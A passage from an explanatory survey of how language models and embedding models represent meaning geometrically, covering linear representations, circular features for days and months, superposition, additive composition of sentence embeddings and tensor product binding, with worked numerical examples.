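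The model also suggests why synonyms do badly. Sofa and couch have nearly the same attributes, and there is no reason to expect whatever separates them to separate another pair of synonyms, so there is no common offset to find. Korchinski and colleagues say their model does not cover words with several senses, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in hierarchies. An attribute whose effect depends on another attribute would also break the derivation, which relies on the factors being independent.

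### From word counts to next-word prediction

A large language model predicts the next token from everything before it, rather than factorising a table of word pairs. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) argues that this task also leads to a factorisation, but of a table with one row per word and one column per context. Each entry records whether the word ever follows that context in the training data. After centring, the main components of this table determine the directions of the word and context vectors.

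For sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is …", the largest component separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. In a simplified version of training, the model learns the largest components first, so it learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

The proofs require strong simplifications. They treat each context's vector as freely adjustable, although a real model's layers have to compute it. They also assume at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, whereas Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The argument makes it plausible that co-occurrence also shapes large models, but it does not show that their hidden states follow exact analogies.

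### The linear representation hypothesis

Most research on hidden states starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions. The strong form covers all features, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak form covers only some features and is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that the failed feature was not one of them.

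Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch published the best-known mathematical version in 2023. They study concepts defined by pairs of words, such as king and queen for gender. They ask whether the difference between the two words lies along the same direction for every pair, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They had to decide how to measure angles before they could connect these three questions.

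In its last step, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for that token. If we double the first coordinate of every token vector and halve the first coordinate of every hidden state, all the dot products stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. We therefore can't determine from the predictions alone which angle is correct.

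Park and colleagues rescale the space so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They call the resulting dot product the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a single invertible matrix that brings hidden states and token vectors into a shared space without changing any output probability. In that space, the same vector can be used both to measure a concept and to change it, and adding one concept's vector should not change the probabilities of unrelated concepts. In Llama-2-7b, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation, plurality and capitals, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

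Lee and colleagues point out that the theory applies only to the last layer, because it depends on the direct step from hidden state to token scores. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear features, and the strongest effects from changing them, in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch. Researchers who cite the theory to justify adding a vector in a middle layer are applying it to a case it does not cover.

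The right angles are also weaker evidence than they appear. Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Golechha and colleagues added that whitening, a rescaling that makes the vectors vary equally in all directions, can bring random vectors close to right angles even when the concepts are not independent. This objection does not apply to the theory's claims about interventions, since a random vector would be unlikely to turn "king" into "queen".

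### Days and months on a circle

The days of the week, like opposites, cannot have a constant offset, because adding it seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the vectors for the days in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B instead lie on a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

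When the days of the week lie on a circle, the step from one day to the next is a rotation of about 51 degrees, and the analogy formula gives wrong answers. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51 and so on, then Tuesday − Monday + Thursday, which should give Friday, points to 136 degrees. The nearest day is Thursday, at 154 degrees, which is one of the inputs. If we discard the inputs, the formula returns Wednesday.

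Engels and colleagues also changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But *Arithmetic in the wild*, a later paper by Feucht and others (2026), reports that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition, so a model can contain a circle without using it to calculate.

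Other researchers have found numbers arranged in spirals, and token positions stored in concentric layers in an older type of network. These cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single line, but they are compatible with the idea that features add up. For example, a point on a circle is the sum of two fixed directions, one multiplied by a cosine and the other by a sine. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) writes the hidden state as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, where each contribution may trace a curve or a surface instead of a line.

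To find such a curve, Modell's method looks for functions of a concept that a linear probe can predict well, then estimates a direction for each function. He applied it to Llama-2-7b with the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books. The resulting curve bends through several dimensions, which lets linear probes roughly separate the decades. Adding vectors that follow this curve shifted the release year the model gave towards a chosen target. A straight direction for "later" is therefore only one of the model's several linear features for time.

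### Where the circles come from

Karkada and colleagues trace the circles to a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March should occur together about as often as June and August.

The four seasons make a small example. Suppose the PMI of a season with itself is 1, with either neighbouring season 0, and with the opposite season −0.6. The two largest coordinates of the vectors that reproduce these numbers are

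- winter (.89, 0)
- spring (0, .89)
- summer (−.89, 0)
- autumn (0, −.89)

These are four points on a circle, in order. Two smaller coordinates of 0.32 supply the rest. The general rule is a standard theorem that waves can reproduce any table that stays the same when we shift all its items by one step around a cycle. For the months, the largest pair of coordinates is a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, which puts the months on a circle. Further pairs complete two or more cycles per year and add smaller ripples.

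Karkada and colleagues also calculate the size of the ripples. When the association between words decays exponentially with distance, the wave with n cycles has a variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means slower decay. With σ = 1, the first wave has 3.7 times the variance of the second, which is why a plot of the two largest coordinates looks like a clean circle.

Years do not repeat in a cycle, so the same calculation places them along an open curve. Places vary in two dimensions, and their largest coordinates change slowly across the map. A linear probe can therefore recover approximate dates or map positions from a few coordinates, and each further coordinate makes the estimate more precise. The predicted shapes matched those in vectors trained on Wikipedia, text embeddings, and the hidden states of large language models.

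The circle of months was as robust as the king and queen analogy. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table and built vectors of 1,000 numbers for 25,000 words. The months, excluding "May" because it is also a verb, still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to place December far from August. A few strongly seasonal words restored the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

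The same kind of explanation covers both shapes. Independent attributes with two values produce constant offsets, and a concept that varies smoothly around a cycle produces a circle. The proofs apply to static word vectors. In a language model, context also matters. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers than in earlier ones.

### The gaps between the days

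A plot that shows the days of the week in a circle suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday also mean something, perhaps Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They averaged the hidden states for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the hidden state of the day's token along the curve in layer 2.

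Equal steps along the curve had unequal effects. Later layers hardly changed when the hidden state was near a day, but changed abruptly between two days, as if the model had switched from one to the other. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the curve, so the pattern looks more like seven spokes than a ring. When Gupta and colleagues instead moved the hidden state in layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. That may explain why earlier researchers, who worked near the output, saw a continuous ring.

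They then looked for texts that would fill the gaps. In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour shifted the day's vector towards a neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the vector along the curve had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, but moving it along the difference between late and early hours changed the prediction by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain mostly moved the vector along a day's spoke. Almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages also left the gaps empty.

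The result is consistent with the explanation from word counts. The symmetry fixes where the seven day names lie relative to one another, but with only seven names, the counts among them give no information about the space between them. Release years differ because Modell had works from every part of his range. Other circles and curves have to be tested individually to see whether they are continuous.

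### Linear only when frequent

Facts such as a country's largest city raise a separate question, because a relation can be linear without having a constant offset. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, use a more flexible formula:

object ≈ W · subject + b

"Subject" is the hidden state for a name such as "France" in a middle layer, and "object" is the final hidden state from which the model produces the answer. The matrix W and vector b are the same for the whole relation. A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves the subject unchanged. The researchers estimate W by measuring how small changes in the subject affect the object and averaging the result over eight examples.

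Evan Hernandez and colleagues found in 2024 that this formula works for over 80% of pairs of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of pairs of stars and their constellations. Whether it works doesn't depend only on whether the model has learned the facts, since the formula fits companies and their chief executives poorly even though the model has learned those pairs well.

Merullo and colleagues suspected that frequency was responsible. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's hidden state and checking whether the model then gave the answer for a different subject. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's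 frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's.

Success was consistently above 90% for relations whose pairs appeared together often enough, on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It did not matter when in training a relation reached this number. Some relations below the threshold were also linear, so high frequency is nearly sufficient but not necessary. Larger models appeared to need fewer co-occurrences, but this is uncertain with only three models.

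This evidence is all correlational. Common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how simply people phrase them. An experiment could test whether frequency is the cause by adding sentences about a rare relation to the training text and checking whether the relation becomes linear. Until then, frequency is still a useful guide for anyone who plans to do arithmetic with a relation. For example, a direction for capitals is more likely to work than one for chief executives.

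### More features than dimensions

If each feature has its own direction, and all the directions are at right angles to each other, a hidden state with 4,096 numbers can hold only 4,096 features. A model presumably has to represent many more than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features use directions that are only nearly at right angles.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two requirements. The first is that the hidden state must be a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the feature's value. The second is that a linear probe must be able to recover each value to within a small error ε. Any probe picks up a little of the other active features. If at most k features are active at once and each changes the probe's output by less than ε/k, the total error stays below ε.

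Random directions satisfy this condition when the number of dimensions is around k² log m, where k is the number of features active at once and m is the total number of features. Because the requirement grows with the logarithm of m, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the dimensions needed, while doubling the number of simultaneously active features quadruples them. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. Linear probes therefore need more dimensions than non-linear decoders, for which about k log(m/k) are known to be enough. Adding a simple non-linear step after each probe does not remove this difference.

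The calculation shows that superposition is possible, but not that language models use it in this way. It also doesn't give a number for a particular model, because the formulas leave out constant factors. It does show that, contrary to a common assumption, feature vectors can point in similar directions and still be read perfectly, as long as each feature's probe is at right angles to the vectors of the other features. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71 between them. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector, while the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for the cat vector and 1 for the happy vector.

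### What a testable claim has to specify

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes four versions of the hypothesis, in which a feature is an offset between hidden states, a probe, one term in a sum, or a subspace of several dimensions. Offsets and probes are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when we rescale the space. If we double the first coordinate of every hidden state, an offset's first coordinate also doubles, but we must halve a probe's first coordinate to get the same readings.

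The usual evidence for these hypotheses consists of cosines, but none of the hypotheses defines an angle. Yao and colleagues give an example of the problem from attention blocks, which compare tokens through dot products of two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In the standard design, we can stretch the queries along one direction and shrink the keys to compensate, and the model still computes the same function. A cosine between two queries therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce. The objection matters less for experiments that add a vector and observe the output, as long as the vector is rescaled along with the space.

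Lee and colleagues start from the problem with the weak form and reach a similar conclusion. They think we can't say whether the hypothesis is true until we specify the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable error. Even a familiar label can mean different things to different researchers. One group uses "gender" for the step from "king" to "queen", while another uses it for a bias in sentences about nurses.

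Whether a linear probe can read the board from a model trained on Othello transcripts depends on how the pieces are labeled. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. If we accept an error of 5%, this model represents the board linearly only when pieces are labeled by player relative to the current turn instead of by color.

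## Whether a sentence's embedding is the sum of its parts

Additive composition is the claim that a text's embedding is the sum of vectors for its parts. The claim is only informative if the same vector for each part works across many texts. Mean pooling does not guarantee this, because the vector for "comedy" can differ from one sentence to the next. To test the claim, researchers have to decide what the parts are and find a vector for each.

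### Finding vectors for the parts

The simplest vector for a part is the embedding of that part alone, but the model may treat "Boston" differently inside a sentence. The alternative is to work backwards from texts that contain the part. Suppose a model has embedded three requests for films:

| Request | Adventure | Comedy | Newark | Boston | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure film in Newark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (3, 1) |
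| Adventure film in Boston | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Comedy in Newark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (4, 3) |

We call the table of ones and zeros A and the table of embeddings U. We look for a table X, with one vector per concept, such that AX = U. One solution is (1, 1) for adventure, (2, 3) for comedy, (2, 0) for Newark and (0, 1) for Boston. Adventure plus Newark, for example, gives (3, 1). When there are many more texts than concepts, an exact solution rarely exists, so we take the X with the smallest squared error.

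Other solutions fit equally well. If we add (5, 5) to both genres and subtract it from both cities, every sum stays the same. We therefore learn little from the vector for comedy by itself, but comedy minus adventure is (1, 2) in every solution.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, remove this ambiguity by averaging. To find a vector for "green", they average the embeddings of "a green bike", "a green house" and any other green texts in the set, then subtract the average of all the texts in the set. The result, which they call an ideal word, describes how green texts differ from the average text, so it depends on which other colours the set includes. If the set contains every combination of colour and object, adding the ideal words for a colour and an object to the overall average gives the additive approximation with the smallest squared error. On such a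 set, the two methods predict the same embeddings.

An ideal word can differ from the embedding of the real word. Trager and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn the results into images. In the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green", presumably because of greenhouses. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects. Adding the ideal words for "green" and "house" produced images of green-coloured houses, because "green" refers to colour with most of the other objects.

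They also explain why CLIP's caption embeddings should be roughly additive. CLIP treats the dot product of a caption's embedding and an image's embedding as the logarithm of the probability that the two occur together, up to a constant. The logarithm turns products into sums, as it did for word counts. The caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the parts of the caption are independent given any image, which means, for example, that knowing the colour does not change the probabilities of the objects. A photo of a greenhouse does not meet this condition, because "green" fits it mainly in combination with "house".

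The approximation is good enough to classify images. MIT-States is a set of photos labelled with an attribute and an object, with 28,175 possible pairs. When Trager and colleagues compared each photo with a caption for every pair, CLIP's accuracy was 7.7%. It rose to 11.5% with only 360 ideal words, and to 10.0% with the embeddings of the real words. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe photos, the full captions were the most accurate, at 12.4%, compared with 10.8% for ideal words and 8.4% for real words.

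These scores don't measure how additive the embeddings are. Trager and colleagues prove that the approximation gives the same answer as the full captions whenever the best attribute for an image doesn't depend on the object, and the best object doesn't depend on the attribute. That can hold even if the sums differ somewhat from the real embeddings, so to measure additivity, we have to compare the two directly.

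### Predicting a combination left out of the fit

A leave-one-out test predicts each text's embedding from part vectors fitted to all the other texts. In the film example, the left-out text is a request for a comedy in Boston, and the prediction is (2, 3) + (0, 1) = (2, 4). If the real embedding is (2.5, 3.5), the cosine is 0.99 and the distance is 0.71. If the fit had included this text, the distance would have been only 0.18, because the fit would have spread the mismatch over all four texts. Measuring error on texts used in the fit therefore makes embeddings look more additive than they are.

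We can get the same prediction without any part vectors. If we start with comedy in Newark, subtract adventure in Newark and add adventure in Boston, we get (4, 3) − (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 4). This is the word2vec analogy formula applied to whole texts, with the four requests as the corners of a parallelogram. It has the same weakness, in that a prediction can be close to the right answer simply because all the candidates are close together.

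In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the test on 2,458 sentences from conversations with virtual assistants. Each sentence is labelled with three or four of 47 concepts, in 90 different combinations. As a baseline, they repeated the test 100 times with the rows of A shuffled, so that sentences had the labels of other sentences. They compared SBERT (a small encoder trained to compare sentences), an OpenAI embedding model and Llama-2-7b.

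| Model | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled | Top five, real labels | Top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The last two columns show how often the right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction. For all three models, this happened far more often with the real labels than with shuffled ones, so their embeddings are partly additive.

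Llama has the highest cosine, 0.94, but even wrong labels give 0.82 because its embeddings are crowded together, so almost any prediction has a high cosine. Llama's rank after correcting for this depends on the method. Its gap over the wrong-label baseline is 0.12, compared with 0.29 for SBERT. But Llama also had less room to improve, and its gap is 65% of the largest possible (1 minus the baseline), compared with 56% for SBERT. Llama came last in the search for the right combination, a test that depends only on the order of the candidates.

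These results are limited in two ways. The labels are types of information, such as location, genre and theatre name, rather than values such as Newark or comedy. Guo and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of labels before fitting, about 27 sentences per combination on average, which removed much of what is particular to each sentence. The test therefore shows that the average embedding of requests with a location, a genre and a theatre name is roughly the sum of three vectors, but the embedding of an individual request may be much further from that sum.

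### Additivity by layer and training stage

Guo and colleagues also tested the hidden states of each SBERT layer and found that the cosine stayed near 0.94 from layer 1 to layer 5, then dropped to 0.78 in the sixth and last layer. They suggest that the last layer specialises in its task at the expense of additivity. But the baseline fell even more over the same step, from 0.83 to 0.49, so most of the drop comes from the embeddings spreading out. The gap between the cosine and the baseline, as a share of the largest possible gap, rose from 0.49 at layer 0 to 0.66 at layer 5, then fell to 0.56, a much smaller decline than the raw cosines suggest.

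At layer 0, before any attention block, the right combination was in the top five 59% of the time, the same as in the final embedding. The rate peaked at 66% at layer 4. A text's vector at layer 0 is little more than an average of fixed token vectors, so it is almost automatically additive in its words. Much of the success in this test could therefore come from words that similar requests share, such as "movie" or "playing", rather than from anything the later layers compute.

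Guo and colleagues tested copies of BERT saved at different stages of training. Before training, the cosine was 0.988 for both real and shuffled labels. After 20,000 steps it was 0.88 for real labels and 0.77 for shuffled ones, and after two million steps it was 0.95 and 0.91. They conclude that additivity emerges from training. But as a share of the largest possible gap, the difference between the two cosines rose from 0.02 to 0.47 in the first 20,000 steps and then hardly changed, ending at 0.49.

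The right combination ranked in the top five 44% of the time for the untrained network and 44 to 55% of the time for the trained versions. An untrained network has learned no meanings, but its output still depends on which tokens went in. A high retrieval score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to combine meanings, even when the score with shuffled labels is only 4%. A stricter baseline would keep the labels and replace the model with an untrained one or a simple word count.

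The method also works on the parts of words. Guo and colleagues split 278 words such as "weightily" into a root and suffixes and predicted their word2vec vectors. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was only 0.44, though this was higher than in any of the shuffled runs.

### Compounds and other ways to combine two vectors

A sum is only one way to combine two vectors. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared six composition functions, formulas that predict the embedding of a compound such as "bookstore" from the embeddings u and v of its two words:

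- Addition uses u + v.
- Weighted addition uses αu + βv, with the same two weights for all compounds.
- Multiplication multiplies matching coordinates of u and v.
- Dilation stretches the part of v that lies along u.
- Ridge regression multiplies u and v by separate fitted matrices and adds the results.
- A small neural network learns a non-linear function of u and v.

They tested these on 8,956 English compounds and measured the cosine between each compound's predicted and real embeddings. As a baseline, they took the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds. The separation in the table below measures how much the two sets of cosines differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they don't overlap.

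| Embedding model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge regression | Separation, addition | Separation, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

For the first three models, addition averaged 0.772, and ridge regression, the best method, averaged 0.868. Weighted addition and dilation gave almost the same results as plain addition, and the neural network did no better than ridge regression on any of the four models. Multiplication failed everywhere, with cosines near zero or below. One likely reason is that it loses signs. If both words have −2 in some coordinate, their product has +4, but the compound probably has a negative number there.

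Ridge regression is still additive, since it adds one vector for the first word and one for the second. But it gives a word different vectors in the two positions, so it can distinguish "houseboat" from "boathouse", which plain addition cannot. For a model with 768 dimensions, it also fits more than a million numbers while addition fits none, so the more informative result is that addition comes so close to matching it.

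BERT has the highest cosine for addition and by far the lowest separation. As with Llama, the high cosine mostly reflects crowding, because random pairs of compounds also score high.

Nagar and colleagues then made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", by joining words at random. With Mistral's embeddings, addition predicted these slightly better than real compounds, with a cosine of 0.862 against 0.854. They conclude that additivity comes from the architecture of embedding models and not from their training data. The result shows that addition can predict a compound's embedding even if the model has never seen the compound. But addition predicted BERT's embeddings poorly, and BERT is also a transformer, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

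Another reason for doubt is that real compounds fit, on average, almost as well as invented ones, even though the real ones include "hotdog" and "hamstring", whose meanings don't follow from their parts. Perhaps there are too few such compounds to affect the average. Or the cosine may depend largely on shared spelling, since "hotdog" contains the letters of both "hot" and "dog" whatever it means. The dataset includes people's ratings of how far each compound's meaning follows from its parts, so comparing the errors with these ratings could help distinguish between the two explanations.

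A further test with 25 adjectives and 25 nouns is easier to interpret. For the Google and Mistral models, the embedding of "red ball" was closest to that of "red-colored ball". The sum of the embeddings of "red" and "ball" was second, closer than "ball is red-colored" and much closer than either word alone. So for simple phrases, adding two vectors can approximate the phrase's embedding better than some paraphrases do. With OpenAI's model, the sum was not clearly closer than the sentence paraphrases.

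Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report high additivity for CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP 2. They compared the embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the embeddings for "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". They give no shuffled baseline, but we can estimate one from their figures. If three vectors of length 1 all have cosine c with one another, each vector has a cosine of 2c/√(2 + 2c) with the sum of the other two, even if none of it comes from combining them.

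| Model | Cosine between the two single prompts | Estimated baseline | Measured cosine with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

CLIP and the smaller SigLIP 2 are well above the estimate, so their additivity is real. The larger SigLIP 2 has a higher raw cosine than BERT, but it exceeds the estimate only slightly, and by no more than BERT does. These prompts are also an easy case, because a list of two nouns has no grammar that could change what either noun means. Zaazou and Thomas think that training on images and captions rewards models more for detecting important words than for capturing the structure of phrases.

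### Overlap, difference and union of sentences

If a sentence's embedding is the sum of its parts, subtracting the embedding of sentence B from that of sentence A should leave the parts found only in A. Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, along with two related operations, overlap and union. Suppose A describes Emma walking in the park and taking photographs, and B describes her walking in the park and admiring the flowers. The overlap is the walk, the difference A − B is the photographs, and the union is everything in either sentence.

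Each of the roughly 192,000 examples starts with three consecutive sentences from a news article. GPT-3.5 fused the first with the second, and the second with the third. The middle sentence is the overlap of the two fused sentences, and the first sentence is what remains of the first fused sentence after subtracting the middle sentence. Human judges gave the examples an average of 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the data are fairly noisy.

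Bansal and colleagues set six criteria and applied them to 16 encoders, nine of them large language models. Three of the criteria use the embedding's projection onto the plane through A and B, meaning the vector in that plane closest to the embedding.

| Operation | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The overlap is closer to A and to B than they are to each other | Small SBERT 29%, large models 24–25% |
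| Overlap | Its projection lies between A and B | Nearly always |
| Difference | The difference and B are the least similar pair of the three | Small SBERT 35%, large models 14–20% |
| Difference | The vector A − B is closer to the difference than to B | Small SBERT 76%, large models 49–62% |
| Difference | Its projection lies close to A | Nearly always |
| Union | Its projection lies near the longer vector, or in the middle if A and B are about equally long | In the middle, with A and B about equally long |

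The two projection criteria cannot distinguish overlap from union, because the projections of both lie in the middle. The content two sentences share is very different from their combined content, but a projection's position in the plane hardly reflects the difference.

The subtraction criterion, the fourth in the table, comes closest to testing additive composition. The small SBERT model met it in 76.1% of cases, a larger SBERT in 74.8% and the Universal Sentence Encoder in 74.0%. OLMo, the best large language model, met it in 62.2%, GPT-3 in 56.2% and Qwen in 49.5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the older encoders did better because they were trained only to produce embeddings, while the large models learned mainly to predict the next word. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that was not trained to produce embeddings, scored lowest at 42.8%, which fits this explanation better than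 one based on size.

Comparing against B makes the test easy to pass, though. If A and B have length 1, the dot product of A − B with B is their cosine minus 1, which is never positive. A − B therefore always points at least slightly away from B, and an unrelated sentence would often pass the test too. A harder test would require A − B to be closer to the right difference than to A, or to the differences from other examples.

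The models fail so often because the percentages are averages over several margins by which the right answer had to score higher than the alternatives, and crowded embeddings make a fixed margin harder to reach. Suppose A is (1, 1), B is (0, 1) and the difference sentence is (1, 0). Then A − B equals the difference exactly, and its cosine is 1 with the difference and 0 with B. If every vector gains a third coordinate of 10, A − B is (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with the difference falls to 0.10 while its cosine with B stays at 0. The subtraction removes the same information in both cases, but the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.10.

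The same objection applies to the other two criteria that compare cosines. RoBERTa, which came last on subtraction, was also among the most crowded models in Parupudi's measurements. A second distance measure gave SBERT a similar lead on subtraction, but that measure doesn't subtract the average embedding either. Until someone repeats the test with the average subtracted, the ranking is better evidence of how these encoders behave without correction than of which one stores meanings additively.

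The choice of data may also have helped SBERT. For the difference examples, Bansal and colleagues kept only neighbouring sentences whose embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.25 in various encoders. This favours the encoders used for filtering, because they already place the two sentences far apart.

### What the error contains

In all of these tests, the sum differs from the real embedding by a vector called the residual. One possible cause is that the words mean something together that they don't mean separately. For example, "kick the bucket" means to die, a "hot dog" is a sausage in a bun, and a sarcastic "great job" can mean that someone did badly.

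Models seem to process idioms distinctively. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found attention heads that are often active across different idioms, and stronger attention between the tokens of an idiom. If the model combines these tokens to retrieve a stored meaning, adding vectors fitted to their ordinary uses will not produce that meaning.

But some idioms have parts with meanings of their own. In "spill the beans", "spill" means "reveal" and "beans" means "secret". *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to measure this in BERT. The method compares the embeddings of a sentence containing an idiom and the same sentence with a plain paraphrase instead, then hides one word of the idiom and measures how much the similarity changes. The change should be larger if the hidden word carries part of the figurative meaning. However, the measure ignores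 the sign of the change, so a word that moves the embedding away from the paraphrase counts as much as one that moves it closer.

A residual can also come from badly chosen parts. Guo and colleagues point out that a theatre name can reveal the location even when the sentence has no location label. This makes A wrong for that sentence, so the sum won't match the embedding even if the model is perfectly additive. The same happens if the list of concepts is incomplete. Scaling is another cause, because many encoders divide each embedding by its length, and vectors that added up exactly before this step generally don't afterwards.

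Sometimes an apparent failure of additivity comes from how it is measured. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) split 48 sentences into short statements and looked for the combination of the statements' embeddings closest to the full sentence's embedding. The residual was 0.94 for a small SBERT model and 0.9999 for Qwen3, where 1 would mean that the statements' embeddings account for none of the sentence's embedding. They conclude that a sentence embedding is not a linear combination of its statements' embeddings.

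That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They report cosines of about 0.7 between sentences and their statements, and one statement with a cosine of 0.7 is enough to reduce the residual to about 0.71. The two results probably come from differently scaled spaces. In the same pilot study, Li and colleagues rescaled the embeddings using only the 48 test sentences, which makes so few vectors nearly perpendicular. They withdrew their regression results for this reason, and the residuals may have the same problem.

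Even a correctly measured residual can have more than one explanation. In the film example, the real embedding of a comedy in Boston differs from the sum by (0.5, −0.5). "Comedy in Boston" may have a special meaning for the model. Alternatively, every sentence about a Boston comedy in the data may also mention a low price, which is not on the list of concepts. If the vector for a low price is (0.5, −0.5), leaving it out of the sum produces the same residual.

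To tell these apart, we have to change the data or the list of parts. If price is the cause, adding a column for it to A should reduce the error on texts left out of the fit, and the residual should disappear for Boston comedies that don't mention a price. To test for an idiom, we can compare "hot dog" on a menu with "hot dog" in a sentence about a pet in the sun. If the residual appears only in menu sentences and is about the same in many of them, we can give the phrase its own column in A. The embeddings may then be additive, with "hot dog" as a single part.

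## How word order and roles are represented

Addition gives the same result in any order, so a plain sum of word vectors can't distinguish "the cat chases the dog" from "the dog chases the cat", which use the same words but swap who chases whom. It also can't distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". Real embeddings of the cat and dog sentences can still differ, but a sum of fixed vectors doesn't explain the difference.

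One remedy is to give every combination of word and role its own vector, such as "cat as chaser" and "cat as chased". Sentences that use the same words in different roles then have different sums. But 10,000 nouns and 100 roles would need a million vectors, and a model could not work out the vector for "cat as chased" from the one for "cat as chaser". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties an item to its position.

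### Multiplying fillers by roles

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, which he described at length in 1990, builds the vector for each combination of item and position from two reusable vectors. An item, such as the cat, is called a filler, and a position, such as the chaser, is called a role. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products form a matrix with one row per number in the filler's vector and one column per number in the role's. We add up the matrices for all the pairs to represent the sentence.

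Let cat be (1, 0), dog (0, 1), chaser (1, 0) and chased (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which would have a role of its own, we get:

| Sentence | Chaser | Chased | Sum of products | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat chases the dog | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (1, 1) |
| The dog chases the cat | [[0, 0], [1, 0]] | [[0, 1], [0, 0]] | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | (1, 1) |

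The two sentences have the same plain sum but different matrices. To find out who is chasing, we multiply each matrix by the vector for chaser, (1, 0), which means taking the dot product of each row with that vector. This step, called unbinding, gives (1, 0), the vector for cat, for the first sentence and (0, 1), the vector for dog, for the second.

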